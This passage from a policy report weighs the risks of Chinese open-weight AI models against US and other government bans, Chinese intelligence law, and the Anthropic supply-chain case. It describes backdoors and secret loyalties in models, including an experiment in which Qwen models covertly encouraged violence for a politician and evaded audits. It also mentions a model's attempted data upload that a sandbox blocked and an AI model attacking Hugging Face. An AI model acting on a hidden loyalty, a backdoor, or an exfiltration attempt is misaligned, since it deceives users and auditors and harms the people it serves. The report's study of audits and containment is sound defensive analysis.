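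NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American model, did well against Chinese models when the cloud company Ubicloud tested how well models refuse harmful requests. It averaged 93.6 across five safety scores, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 78.9. But Moonshot's Kimi, which is also Chinese, scored close to the baseline, Anthropic's Claude, so country of origin predicted little in these tests. The tests don't show whether a model has hidden triggers.

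Price is a reason to choose a Chinese model over a closed American one, but probably not over a comparable American open model. Fortune reports large savings relative to closed American models. A company that runs a model itself pays mainly for hardware, so an American open model of similar size and speed should cost about the same as a Chinese one.

However, a developer that switches from Qwen to another base model may lose tools and fine-tuned versions that others have made for Qwen, and will have to repeat its own fine-tuning. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users.

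Buyers outside the United States and China may not want to depend on either country. The French company Mistral still publishes open models, although Europe's share of new derivatives has fallen from 58% at its peak to 4%. South Korea has chosen five organisations, including LG and Naver, to build competitive national models, and Hugging Face reports that three Korean models were trending on its site at once in February 2026.

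For a buyer worried mainly about hidden behaviours, the Allen Institute's Olmo has an advantage over most of these, because outsiders can inspect its training data and code. But its largest version has 32 billion weights, compared with about a trillion for Kimi K2.5. The institute's models had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, while Qwen had 153.6 million in February alone.

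## Government restrictions and the risks they cite

Several governments have restricted Chinese AI models, mostly DeepSeek's and mostly for their own staff. They usually cite risks from DeepSeek's servers and apps, which users can avoid by running the weights on other machines, but the strictest American measures also cover the weights.

### The order to civilian agencies

On 24 July 2026, Markwayne Mullin, the US secretary of homeland security, ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they had. He issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude a supplier from its purchases on security grounds. His department, DHS, published the order on 20 October. The government had issued its first public order under the Act in September 2025, against the software company Acronis, according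 to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

An order under the Act starts with a recommendation from a council of several agencies. The company has 30 days to respond and, if the government issues the order, 60 days to appeal to a federal court in Washington. The council doesn't publish its recommendations (Mayer Brown, *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, 2025), so outsiders can read DHS's stated reasons but not the council's full case against DeepSeek.

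The ban on purchases covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products. The duty to remove products also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". An agency would therefore almost certainly have to remove Rakuten AI 3.0 or Perplexity's R1 1776, even though Rakuten is Japanese and Perplexity is American. It could keep Cursor's Composer 2, because that model's Chinese base came from Moonshot. A model trained only on DeepSeek's answers is a harder case, since it contains none of DeepSeek's weights.

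The order doesn't apply to private users or to the agencies' national security systems, but it affects many private companies that work for the government. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that contractors with the relevant clause in their contracts must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors have supplied or used DeepSeek products in that work. They must report anything they find within three business days. A programmer who used a DeepSeek-based tool on an agency's project could trigger this duty even if the agency never received the tool.

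Agencies can ask for an exception if, for example, removal would disrupt a critical function. They must apply in writing within 60 days of the order and describe how they would reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides whether to grant the exception. If the 60 days began when Mullin signed the order, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. The agencies presumably had the order by then, but a contractor that learned of it in October would have been too late to ask its agency to apply. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) adds that the secretary must review the order within a year and every year after that.

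### DHS's reasons

Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors". Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the reasons, most of which concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government "extensive authority" to access private companies' systems. Users provide personal information when they open an account, and DeepSeek may "track and digitally fingerprint users". Prompts typed into its applications "may result in the transfer of sensitive data to the PRC", and that data could "produce actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programmes.

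DHS also cited research that found "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Its only quoted claim about hidden dangers in the models is that they "themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." MeriTalk also reports a warning that the models could generate inaccurate, biased or harmful content.

Self-hosting on isolated machines avoids all the data problems in this list and doesn't require the iPhone app. That leaves malware, vulnerabilities and the warning about content as reasons to ban self-hosted weights.

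The evidence for that sentence looks thin, though DHS says only "may". IBTimes UK links it to the research on the iPhone app, but we can learn very little about the weights from flaws in the app, which come from the people who programmed it. "Malware" is also an odd word for weights in a safe format. "Other security vulnerabilities" better describes what might be wrong, since it could include a backdoor or the weakness to agent hijacking that CAISI found in DeepSeek's 2025 models.

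A government doesn't need proof of a backdoor to stop using a product. If replacing a DeepSeek tool costs an agency $50,000, and a backdoor in it could do $50 million of damage, replacement is worthwhile when the chance of that damage is above one in 1,000. No evidence on detecting backdoors can show with much confidence that the chance is lower than that. But the same reasoning applies to Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi, and CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that DeepSeek is the only Chinese model the order names. It would be strange to omit the others if DHS's main worry were hidden behaviour in Chinese weights.

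China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to the order, saying that Beijing opposes "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues". That objection is about American motives and doesn't address the claim that Chinese authorities could access users' data. According to Bot Mutiny, neither the published notice nor TechCrunch's report on it includes a statement from DeepSeek.

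### Defence and intelligence

Congress had already restricted the military's use of DeepSeek in December 2025, in section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The section, available in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the secretary of defense 30 days to require the removal of "any artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek from the department's systems and devices. The order also had to cover AI from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from companies that High Flyer funds, supports or owns at least 20% of. Contractors can't use AI from any of these companies to carry out a defence contract.

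This wording covers weights on the Pentagon's own machines, because it depends on who developed the AI, whether the AI is used through a website or a downloaded file. It is less clear whether the wording covers someone else's fine-tuned version of a DeepSeek model. Such a version may still consist mostly of weights that DeepSeek trained, but Congress didn't mention third-party products here, as DHS later did. Congress also didn't say why it singled out DeepSeek, so we can't tell from the section which risk it had in mind.

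The secretary can waive the ban for research, security testing, some military and intelligence operations, and critical functions. The testing exception matters because a department that deleted every copy would have trouble finding out whether the weights contained anything harmful.

For other Chinese companies, the secretary only had to consider a ban. He can exclude a company's AI if he decides that it threatens national security and the company meets one of several conditions, such as being domiciled in China or appearing on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Kharon reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba to that list in February 2026, then quickly withdrew the notice without explanation. DLA Piper (2026) describes the Pentagon's June list as almost identical to the February one, which suggests that Alibaba is on it. If so, the secretary could exclude Alibaba's Qwen without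 a new law, but the listing alone doesn't exclude it.

Congress also restricted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' systems in December 2025, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, and the director of national intelligence have since issued orders against DeepSeek under the 2018 Act. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that neither order details its reasons, and that DHS's order is broader because it includes products developed using DeepSeek implementations. The ban under the Act is therefore wider for civilian agencies than for the military and intelligence agencies, though one would expect the opposite if the government had matched the rules to the danger.

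### Bills and contract terms

Members of Congress have proposed other restrictions whose scope depends heavily on definitions. One Senate bill covers the DeepSeek "application" and any successor application or service from High Flyer, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. A lawyer could argue that a file of weights is neither an application nor a service, but the same argument would fail under section 1532.

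According to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*, the No Adversarial AI Act, which lawmakers proposed in June 2025, would ban DeepSeek on government devices, set up a registry of AI systems from foreign adversaries, and create a process for removing systems from it. The removal process could be useful if it rewarded publishers for providing evidence, such as training data or checkpoints. But publishers would have no reason to provide that evidence if the decision depended only on where they were based.

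The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, proposed a restriction based on nationality and then softened it. An early draft of its contract terms prohibited "foreign AI systems", including any component that a non-American organisation had developed or controlled (quoted in JD Supra's *AI for GSA Contractors*). Taken literally, this would have ruled out French and Canadian models, as well as American products with a foreign open-source component.

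Under a revised draft, contractors were to maximise their use of language models from American companies. The draft allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source parts and published research, if they posed no security or foreign-control risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. A Chinese base model that supplies most of a product's weights would be hard to call "incidental". Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA issued terms for immediate use on 1 October, before formal rulemaking. The requirements that ExecutiveGov (2026) describes protect the government's data, for example by stopping contractors from training language models on it.

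### Earlier bans by agencies, states and other countries

Most of the earlier bans came within weeks of DeepSeek's sudden rise in popularity in January 2025. According to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*, the Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking access on 28 January, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred DeepSeek from government devices. The Commerce Department told its staff not to download, view or access any DeepSeek apps or websites. This fits its stated worry that the company might obtain sensitive information, but it doesn't clearly cover weights that a researcher downloads from an American site.

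Texas, New York, Virginia and Tennessee restricted DeepSeek for state employees. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* reports that Virginia's order of 11 February 2025 cites possible access to data by the Chinese government and studies that found unencrypted data transmission and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The order forbids state employees to download or use DeepSeek's AI on state devices, which would probably include the weights. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that also covered other Chinese models.

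Other governments also worried mainly about data. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025 because of concerns over data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). South Korea's intelligence service said that DeepSeek recorded users' keyboard input patterns, which could identify individuals, and sent this data to Chinese servers, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices*. The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report from 6 February 2025 that Australia, Italy and Taiwan had already imposed bans, while France, Ireland and Belgium were considering them.

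The table covers the measures with enough detail to classify. It sorts them by the risks officials named and by whether the ban would apply to weights on a government's own machines.

| Measure | Risks that officials named | Self-hosted weights |
|---|---|---|
| DHS order (2026) | Data reaching China, an insecure app, possible malware or flaws in the models, inaccurate or biased content | Yes, and derivatives from other companies |
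| Section 1532 (2025) | None for DeepSeek | Yes, but derivatives are unclear |
| War Department and intelligence orders (2026) | No details | Probably, as DeepSeek products |
| Virginia's order (2025) | Data reaching China, unencrypted transmission, jailbreaks | Probably |
| US Commerce Department ban (2025) | Access to sensitive information | Unclear, because it names apps and websites |
| South Korean ministries' blocks (2025) | Data collection and leaks | Unclear, because they block access to the service |

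Every measure in the table that has a detailed explanation cites data flow. Only DHS mentions a danger that could be a hidden behaviour in the weights, in one sentence. Political censorship is even less prominent, although researchers have documented it better than any other behaviour. The closest reference to it among these reasons is MeriTalk's mention of biased content.

This doesn't make the early bans unreasonable. In January 2025, an official who tried DeepSeek at work would most likely have used the website or the app, and a block quickly addressed the risk of data flowing out that way. But a ban that officials justified by citing data flow isn't evidence that they found something wrong with the weights.

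### Plans that the Trump administration dropped

In July 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described four plans from the previous year that would have affected private companies as well. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Axios' source said this would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Commerce also circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory to discourage companies from using the models. The White House also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

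The liability plan is the most interesting for hidden behaviours because it would have put the risk on companies that could reduce it. A cloud company can secure its servers and software and restrict what an agent can do, but it can't honestly guarantee that a model has no backdoor. It would have had to accept the liability as a business cost, perhaps by insuring against it, or stop offering the models. If most cloud companies had stopped, the plan would have worked much like a ban.

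Officials who didn't want regulation to hold back innovation stopped all four plans, according to Axios' sources. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, and the success of Moonshot's latest Kimi model revived the idea of a ban. Trade politics, however, discouraged restrictions. A June headline, Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026), attributes the delay to a wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. It relies on unnamed sources, as do the Axios reports on the abandoned plans.

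Commercial interests also complicate the debate. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed AI companies of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources said that these companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. Another described an alternative in which officials would publicise possible backdoors in Chinese models while encouraging American open ones. Officials would need even less evidence to publicise possible backdoors than to impose a ban, and companies may find the publicity just as hard to ignore.

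In August, the White House finished a framework that lets AI companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. It excludes open models and explicitly doesn't restrict them once they are public. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" because it depends on developers' cooperation. He described restrictions on the use of Chinese models as a separate fight, still under negotiation.

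Officials have also complained that Chinese companies copy American models by training on their answers. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other companies of doing this on a large scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The accusation may justify trade penalties, but it has little to do with the safety of the person running the model, because a developer could copy an American model's answers without permission and still release weights with nothing hidden in them. Bot Mutiny notes that the DHS order doesn't cite the advisory.

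### Removing files that anyone can copy

Even a ban on government computers is hard to enforce. The Agriculture Department blocked DeepSeek with a Microsoft security service and recorded one attempt to reach it, according to FedScoop. The Transportation Department at first had trouble blocking all of DeepSeek's web addresses. Blocks like these can stop people from using the website, but they don't stop someone from copying the weights from another site or a colleague's drive and running them offline.

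An agency could search its machines for files whose digests match the ones DeepSeek published. This would find exact copies but miss quantized and fine-tuned ones. To find those, the agency would need the same checks as a buyer looking for an undisclosed base model. For a hosted product, it would usually depend on what the seller knows and is willing to admit.

A wide ban may also make sellers less willing to admit that they use a Chinese base model. Rakuten and Cursor both failed to name their Chinese base models at launch, when there was no federal order to remove such products. An American supplier that could lose its government contracts has a stronger reason to stay quiet. The duty to inquire and report within three days encourages disclosure, because a contractor that hides what it finds risks breaking its contract. The duty helps less if the contractor bought the tool from a company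 that never disclosed the base model.

A nationwide ban would be harder still. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* points out that individuals can still download and run DeepSeek's models under the present order. Under a nationwide ban, the government could probably make large cloud companies stop offering the models, since these companies are few and have a lot to lose. It couldn't recall the copies people already have or stop hosts in other countries from sharing more. Law-abiding businesses would switch to other models, but anyone who wanted DeepSeek's weights badly enough could still get them, perhaps under another name and from a source with no signature to check.

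## Whether a publisher's nationality and reputation should count

Most restrictions on Chinese models are based on who made the model rather than on a fault found in its weights. Whether this is reasonable depends partly on what a government can make a publisher do and partly on how much a buyer can learn by testing the model.

### What Chinese law can compel

People who think nationality should count usually start with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires "any organization or citizen" to support and assist state intelligence work, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, notes that the law doesn't define intelligence work or give anyone an explicit right to refuse. A company could complain if an agency exceeded its powers, though perhaps only to the agency itself. The law has no procedure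 for suspending an improper demand or suing over it. It requires people to keep any intelligence secrets they know, so a publisher ordered to hide a behaviour in its model couldn't legally warn its users.

By Tanner's account, the law describes intelligence work as collecting information to guide decisions and protect national interests. An order to make AI agents leak documents would easily fit that description. An order to put security holes in foreign companies' code would fit less directly, although spies could use the holes later.

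Commentators also disagree about whom the law binds. An earlier draft listed "enterprises", but the final text has only "organizations". Tanner treats this change as a concession that might bring companies little relief. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, thinks lawmakers chose the vaguer word to cover every kind of organisation. She adds that a Chinese parent company can tell its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate, so a publisher wouldn't escape the duty by opening an office abroad.

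Carlsson also argues that the law's wording makes little practical difference. Chinese citizens had to help the intelligence services before 2017, and companies can hardly resist because the legal system is part of the party-state. If she is right, repealing the law wouldn't make Chinese publishers much more independent.

Geopolitechs' *China's New Data Security Regulation* notes that American surveillance law and the laws of many US allies also let governments collect data from companies. It adds that China has promised not to make its companies hand over data they collected abroad. That promise doesn't cover changes to a model's weights, and a foreign customer couldn't enforce it. The clearest difference between the two countries is that American companies have often challenged intelligence demands in court.

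A state could also have a strong motive to tamper with AI models. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists geopolitical competition, intelligence collection and sabotage as possible reasons. According to the paper, a state caught doing this would face diplomatic repercussions and possibly sanctions, whereas an employee would face prosecution. A popular free model would give a state access to many foreign companies at once.

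Current tests miss many implants, so a buyer's opinion after a clean test still depends heavily on their opinion before it. Motive and legal power therefore matter more than they would if tests were reliable. But the Chinese government's legal power to order an implant doesn't show that it has ordered one.

### Reasons to judge the model instead

Opponents of counting nationality can point out that no one has confirmed a case of a major publisher hiding behaviours in its own model. This is much stronger evidence that the practice isn't widespread than that it never happens.

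Publishers also have a commercial reason not to hide behaviours in their models. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (The Cipher Brief, 2024), an opinion piece, argues that the law, which gives the Chinese government power over Chinese companies, has hurt those companies by leading foreign targets of Chinese espionage to scrutinise them more closely. If a Chinese publisher were confirmed to have planted a hidden behaviour, the damage would be much greater and would probably extend to every Chinese model, so the Chinese government would also have something to lose.

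This argument is weakest if the company can't refuse a government order, as the argument from Chinese law claims, because it would then have to comply even if it expected to lose customers. The government might accept the lost exports in return for a backdoor it expected to use only once.

Some opponents of restrictions also distrust the people who call for them. In July 2026, David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting their open-source rivals removed and called them "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue". Axios reports that he has long warned against regulation that would benefit the largest American laboratories in this way.

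These companies do stand to gain, which is a good reason to check their claims about Chinese models. But the claims can still be right, because the companies' interests don't affect what the weights contain or what Chinese law requires. Sacks's objection is most useful against claims that outsiders can't check, such as those based on a private test with unpublished results.

Excluding models by nationality can also make users less safe. When an experimental OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It then turned to a Chinese open-weight model, according to Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. An American open-weight model might also have worked, but a strict ban on Chinese models would have left the investigators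 with fewer options during an attack.

### Secret loyalties

A third group would examine every publisher equally, because a domestic company's model can also contain something its customers don't know about. Microsoft's Lazarus attack requires access to a model's weights, and Help Net Security reports that an attacker could gain that access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Models that a company develops for its own use are therefore exposed too. *AI Integrity* adds that a foreign state could recruit an employee, and that an AI system with access to the training infrastructure might pursue goals of its own.

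One version of this threat is a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. This actor, called the principal, could be a hostile state, but also an executive at the company that trained the model.

Kwon and colleagues cite a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model can defer to a powerful individual in ways that users wouldn't expect. But someone noticed the behaviour, so it isn't an example of a well-hidden loyalty, and the developer may not have intended it.

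Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that these loyalties vary in how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses what to do. At one extreme, an ordinary backdoor has a fixed trigger and a fixed action. At the other, a model would continually judge whether it could help its principal and decide how to do so.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to favour a specific politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even through violence or sabotage. They did this in about 70% of test conversations that met both conditions, compared with at most 2.5% where the user didn't hold such views and at most 1% where a different politician would benefit.

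Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty with five methods that used only the models' outputs, such as asking about it directly or writing the start of an answer for the model to continue. None worked when the auditor knew only that a loyalty might exist, or when the auditor also knew what activated it. When the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, the best result among the three main models came from asking one of them directly, which exposed the loyalty in 17% of answers. Each method produced only 30 answers per model, so the percentages are rough.

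Checking the training data worked better. A second language model read samples of the training conversations and could pick out poisoned ones even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it was less precise than when they were more common.

A publisher's nationality can help auditors decide what to test for. If a Chinese model secretly serves someone, the obvious first guess is the Chinese government. An American model might serve its company's chief executive, the American government or a foreign state that recruited an employee. Guessing correctly gives auditors a somewhat better chance of finding the hidden behaviour, though that chance was still poor in this experiment.

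Second, equal scrutiny means not assuming that American publishers are safe. *Secretly Loyal AIs* (2025) notes that a loyalty can be hard to uncover partly because access policies keep evaluators from the information they need. Buyers can at least inspect the weights of an open Chinese model, but not those of a closed American one. Both are usually harder to check than the Allen Institute's Olmo, whose training data anyone can search.

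A buyer can require the same tests of every publisher and still think some pose more risk than others. Like other publishers, Chinese publishers face threats from hackers and dishonest employees, but their government might also order them to hide behaviours in a model.

### What a clean audit does to prior suspicion

An invented example shows how suspicion and testing combine. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 2% chance that publisher A has put an implant in its model and a 0.2% chance that publisher B has. An audit catches half of all implants and never flags a clean model. If p is the chance before the audit and d is the share of implants it catches, then:

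chance of an implant after a clean audit = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

For publisher A, this is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.98), or about 1%. The table also gives results for an audit that catches 95% of implants.

| | No audit | Clean audit that catches 50% | Clean audit that catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher A | 2% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Publisher B | 0.2% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

A clean audit lowers the odds of hidden behaviours by the same factor for both publishers, so A remains ten times as suspect as B. But the absolute gap shrinks from 1.8 percentage points with no audit to 0.9 with the weaker audit and 0.09 with the better one. A buyer who accepts any risk below 0.5% would accept only B's model after a clean result from the weaker audit, but both models after one from the better audit. Good tests can therefore make nationality irrelevant to a decision even if the buyer's suspicion was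 justified.

The tenfold gap also assumes that the audit works equally well on both publishers and that the buyer has counted the risks they share. If A's government helped it prepare for the audit and cut the detection rate from 50% to 20%, a clean result would leave A at 1.6%. If the buyer left out hackers and insiders, and they add one percentage point to each publisher's risk, the starting figures become 3% and 1.2%, and A's is only 2.5 times B's.

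If the 2% for A is prejudice and the true figure for both publishers is 0.2%, the buyer could do every calculation correctly and still put A's risk after the weaker audit at 1% when it is really 0.1%. The buyer wouldn't discover the mistake from the clean result, because a model would pass this audit about 99% of the time even if the 2% were right. Prejudice in B's favour could be more dangerous. If B's true figure is also 2% and the buyer trusts B too much to audit its model, the buyer accepts ten times the risk they think they do.

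A longer audit record can correct a bad starting estimate. Suppose auditors use the better test on 100 models from different publishers like A, and all of them pass. The chance of this is about 15% if the true rate of implants is 2%, and about 83% if it is 0.2%, so a clean record is more than five times as likely at the lower rate. With the weaker test, it is only about 2.5 times as likely. Better audits therefore also make it easier to find out whether the original suspicion was fair.

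Nobody has measured the starting probability that a real publisher has hidden behaviours in its model. A buyer can still defend a higher estimate for one publisher with reasons that others can check, such as its government's power over it or its past conduct, but not with the ancestry of its engineers.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government warning is not always a good reason to suspect a publisher, because such warnings can follow disputes that have nothing to do with foreign control or hidden behaviours. In early 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, defence secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to designate the company a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United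 States Department of War*. Such a designation lets the government exclude a supplier over risks such as spying or sabotage.

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government in the first case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of reasons "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin found inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". Two months after the designation, White House officials were also drafting guidance to get around it and let agencies adopt new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

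Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the 2018 supply-chain act, which the government also used against DeepSeek. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised military work. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law applies to what a supplier does, regardless of its motives. The dissenting judge thought the law didn't cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

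Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The designation still applies to defence work, despite the ruling in California.

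Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, so this dispute wasn't about an implanted behaviour. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the appeals court's reading of the law doesn't require a foreign adversary or sabotage. The label "supply-chain risk" alone is therefore very weak evidence about whether a publisher hid something in its weights. A buyer has to look at the reasons for the label, for both DeepSeek and Anthropic.

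The majority still had a practical point about depending on a supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment, but that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The concern about training applies to any publisher that trains its own model, but the concern about updates doesn't apply to someone who keeps using the same downloaded weights.

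The case also supports part of the argument for counting nationality. Anthropic publicly refused its own government and won in one of two courts, while Tanner found no comparable way for a Chinese company to challenge an intelligence demand. But the American government showed that it will put heavy commercial pressure on a publisher that refuses. Another company might give in, and its customers might never learn of it.

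### How much trust a use requires

A buyer can decide what a model may do without first settling whether its publisher is honest. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model", including an agent's permissions and sandbox. The table compares three common uses.

| Use | Limited permissions | Blocked outbound traffic | Code scanning | Remaining danger |
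|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline summariser | Restrict it to the documents it needs | Stops it from sending them out | Not needed | Slanted summaries or missing facts |
| Coding assistant with human review | Stop it from running commands | Protects the source code while programmers work, but not the finished program | Finds many familiar flaws | Flaws that the scanner and reviewer both miss |
| Agent with credentials | Limit what it can damage | Helps if the agent needs only a few approved destinations | Checks programs it writes, but not its emails or payments | Misuse of the access it needs |

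An offline summariser needs the least trust because it cannot leak documents and users can check a sample of its summaries against the originals. The publisher's origin matters mainly when the documents cover subjects on which the model may be censored, such as Chinese politics.

An agent with credentials can do the most damage, but its owner can also restrict it the most. Cohere's sandbox stopped Qwen's attempted upload without anyone having to work out why the model tried it. Help Net Security also reports that Microsoft advises requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as running commands or changing permissions. Approval works only if the person takes time to understand each request, which is difficult when an agent makes hundreds a day.

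Another invented example compares these limits with choosing a different publisher. It uses the chances of an implant that remained after the weaker audit, 1% for publisher A and 0.1% for publisher B, and assumes that every implant eventually causes the largest loss the setup allows. If an agent's credentials could cost the company up to $20 million, the expected loss is $200,000 with publisher A and $20,000 with publisher B. If the company restricts the credentials so that it could lose at most $200,000, the expected losses fall to $2,000 and $200.

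In this example, changing publishers cuts the expected loss by a factor of ten, while restricting the credentials cuts it by a factor of 100. The restriction also protects against hackers, insiders and mistakes. For a summariser that could do at most $20,000 of damage, the choice of publisher changes the expected loss by only $180, which wouldn't justify paying much more for a model or accepting a worse one.

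A coding assistant is harder to contain, because its output leaves the sandbox when the company installs the finished program. Scanners find familiar mistakes well, but they may miss a flaw in the program's logic, such as the missing login check in the website DeepSeek-R1 built for CrowdStrike. A reviewer might catch such a flaw, but probably not every time. A company that uses a model to write payment software therefore has more reason to care who trained it than one that uses the same model to summarise reports.
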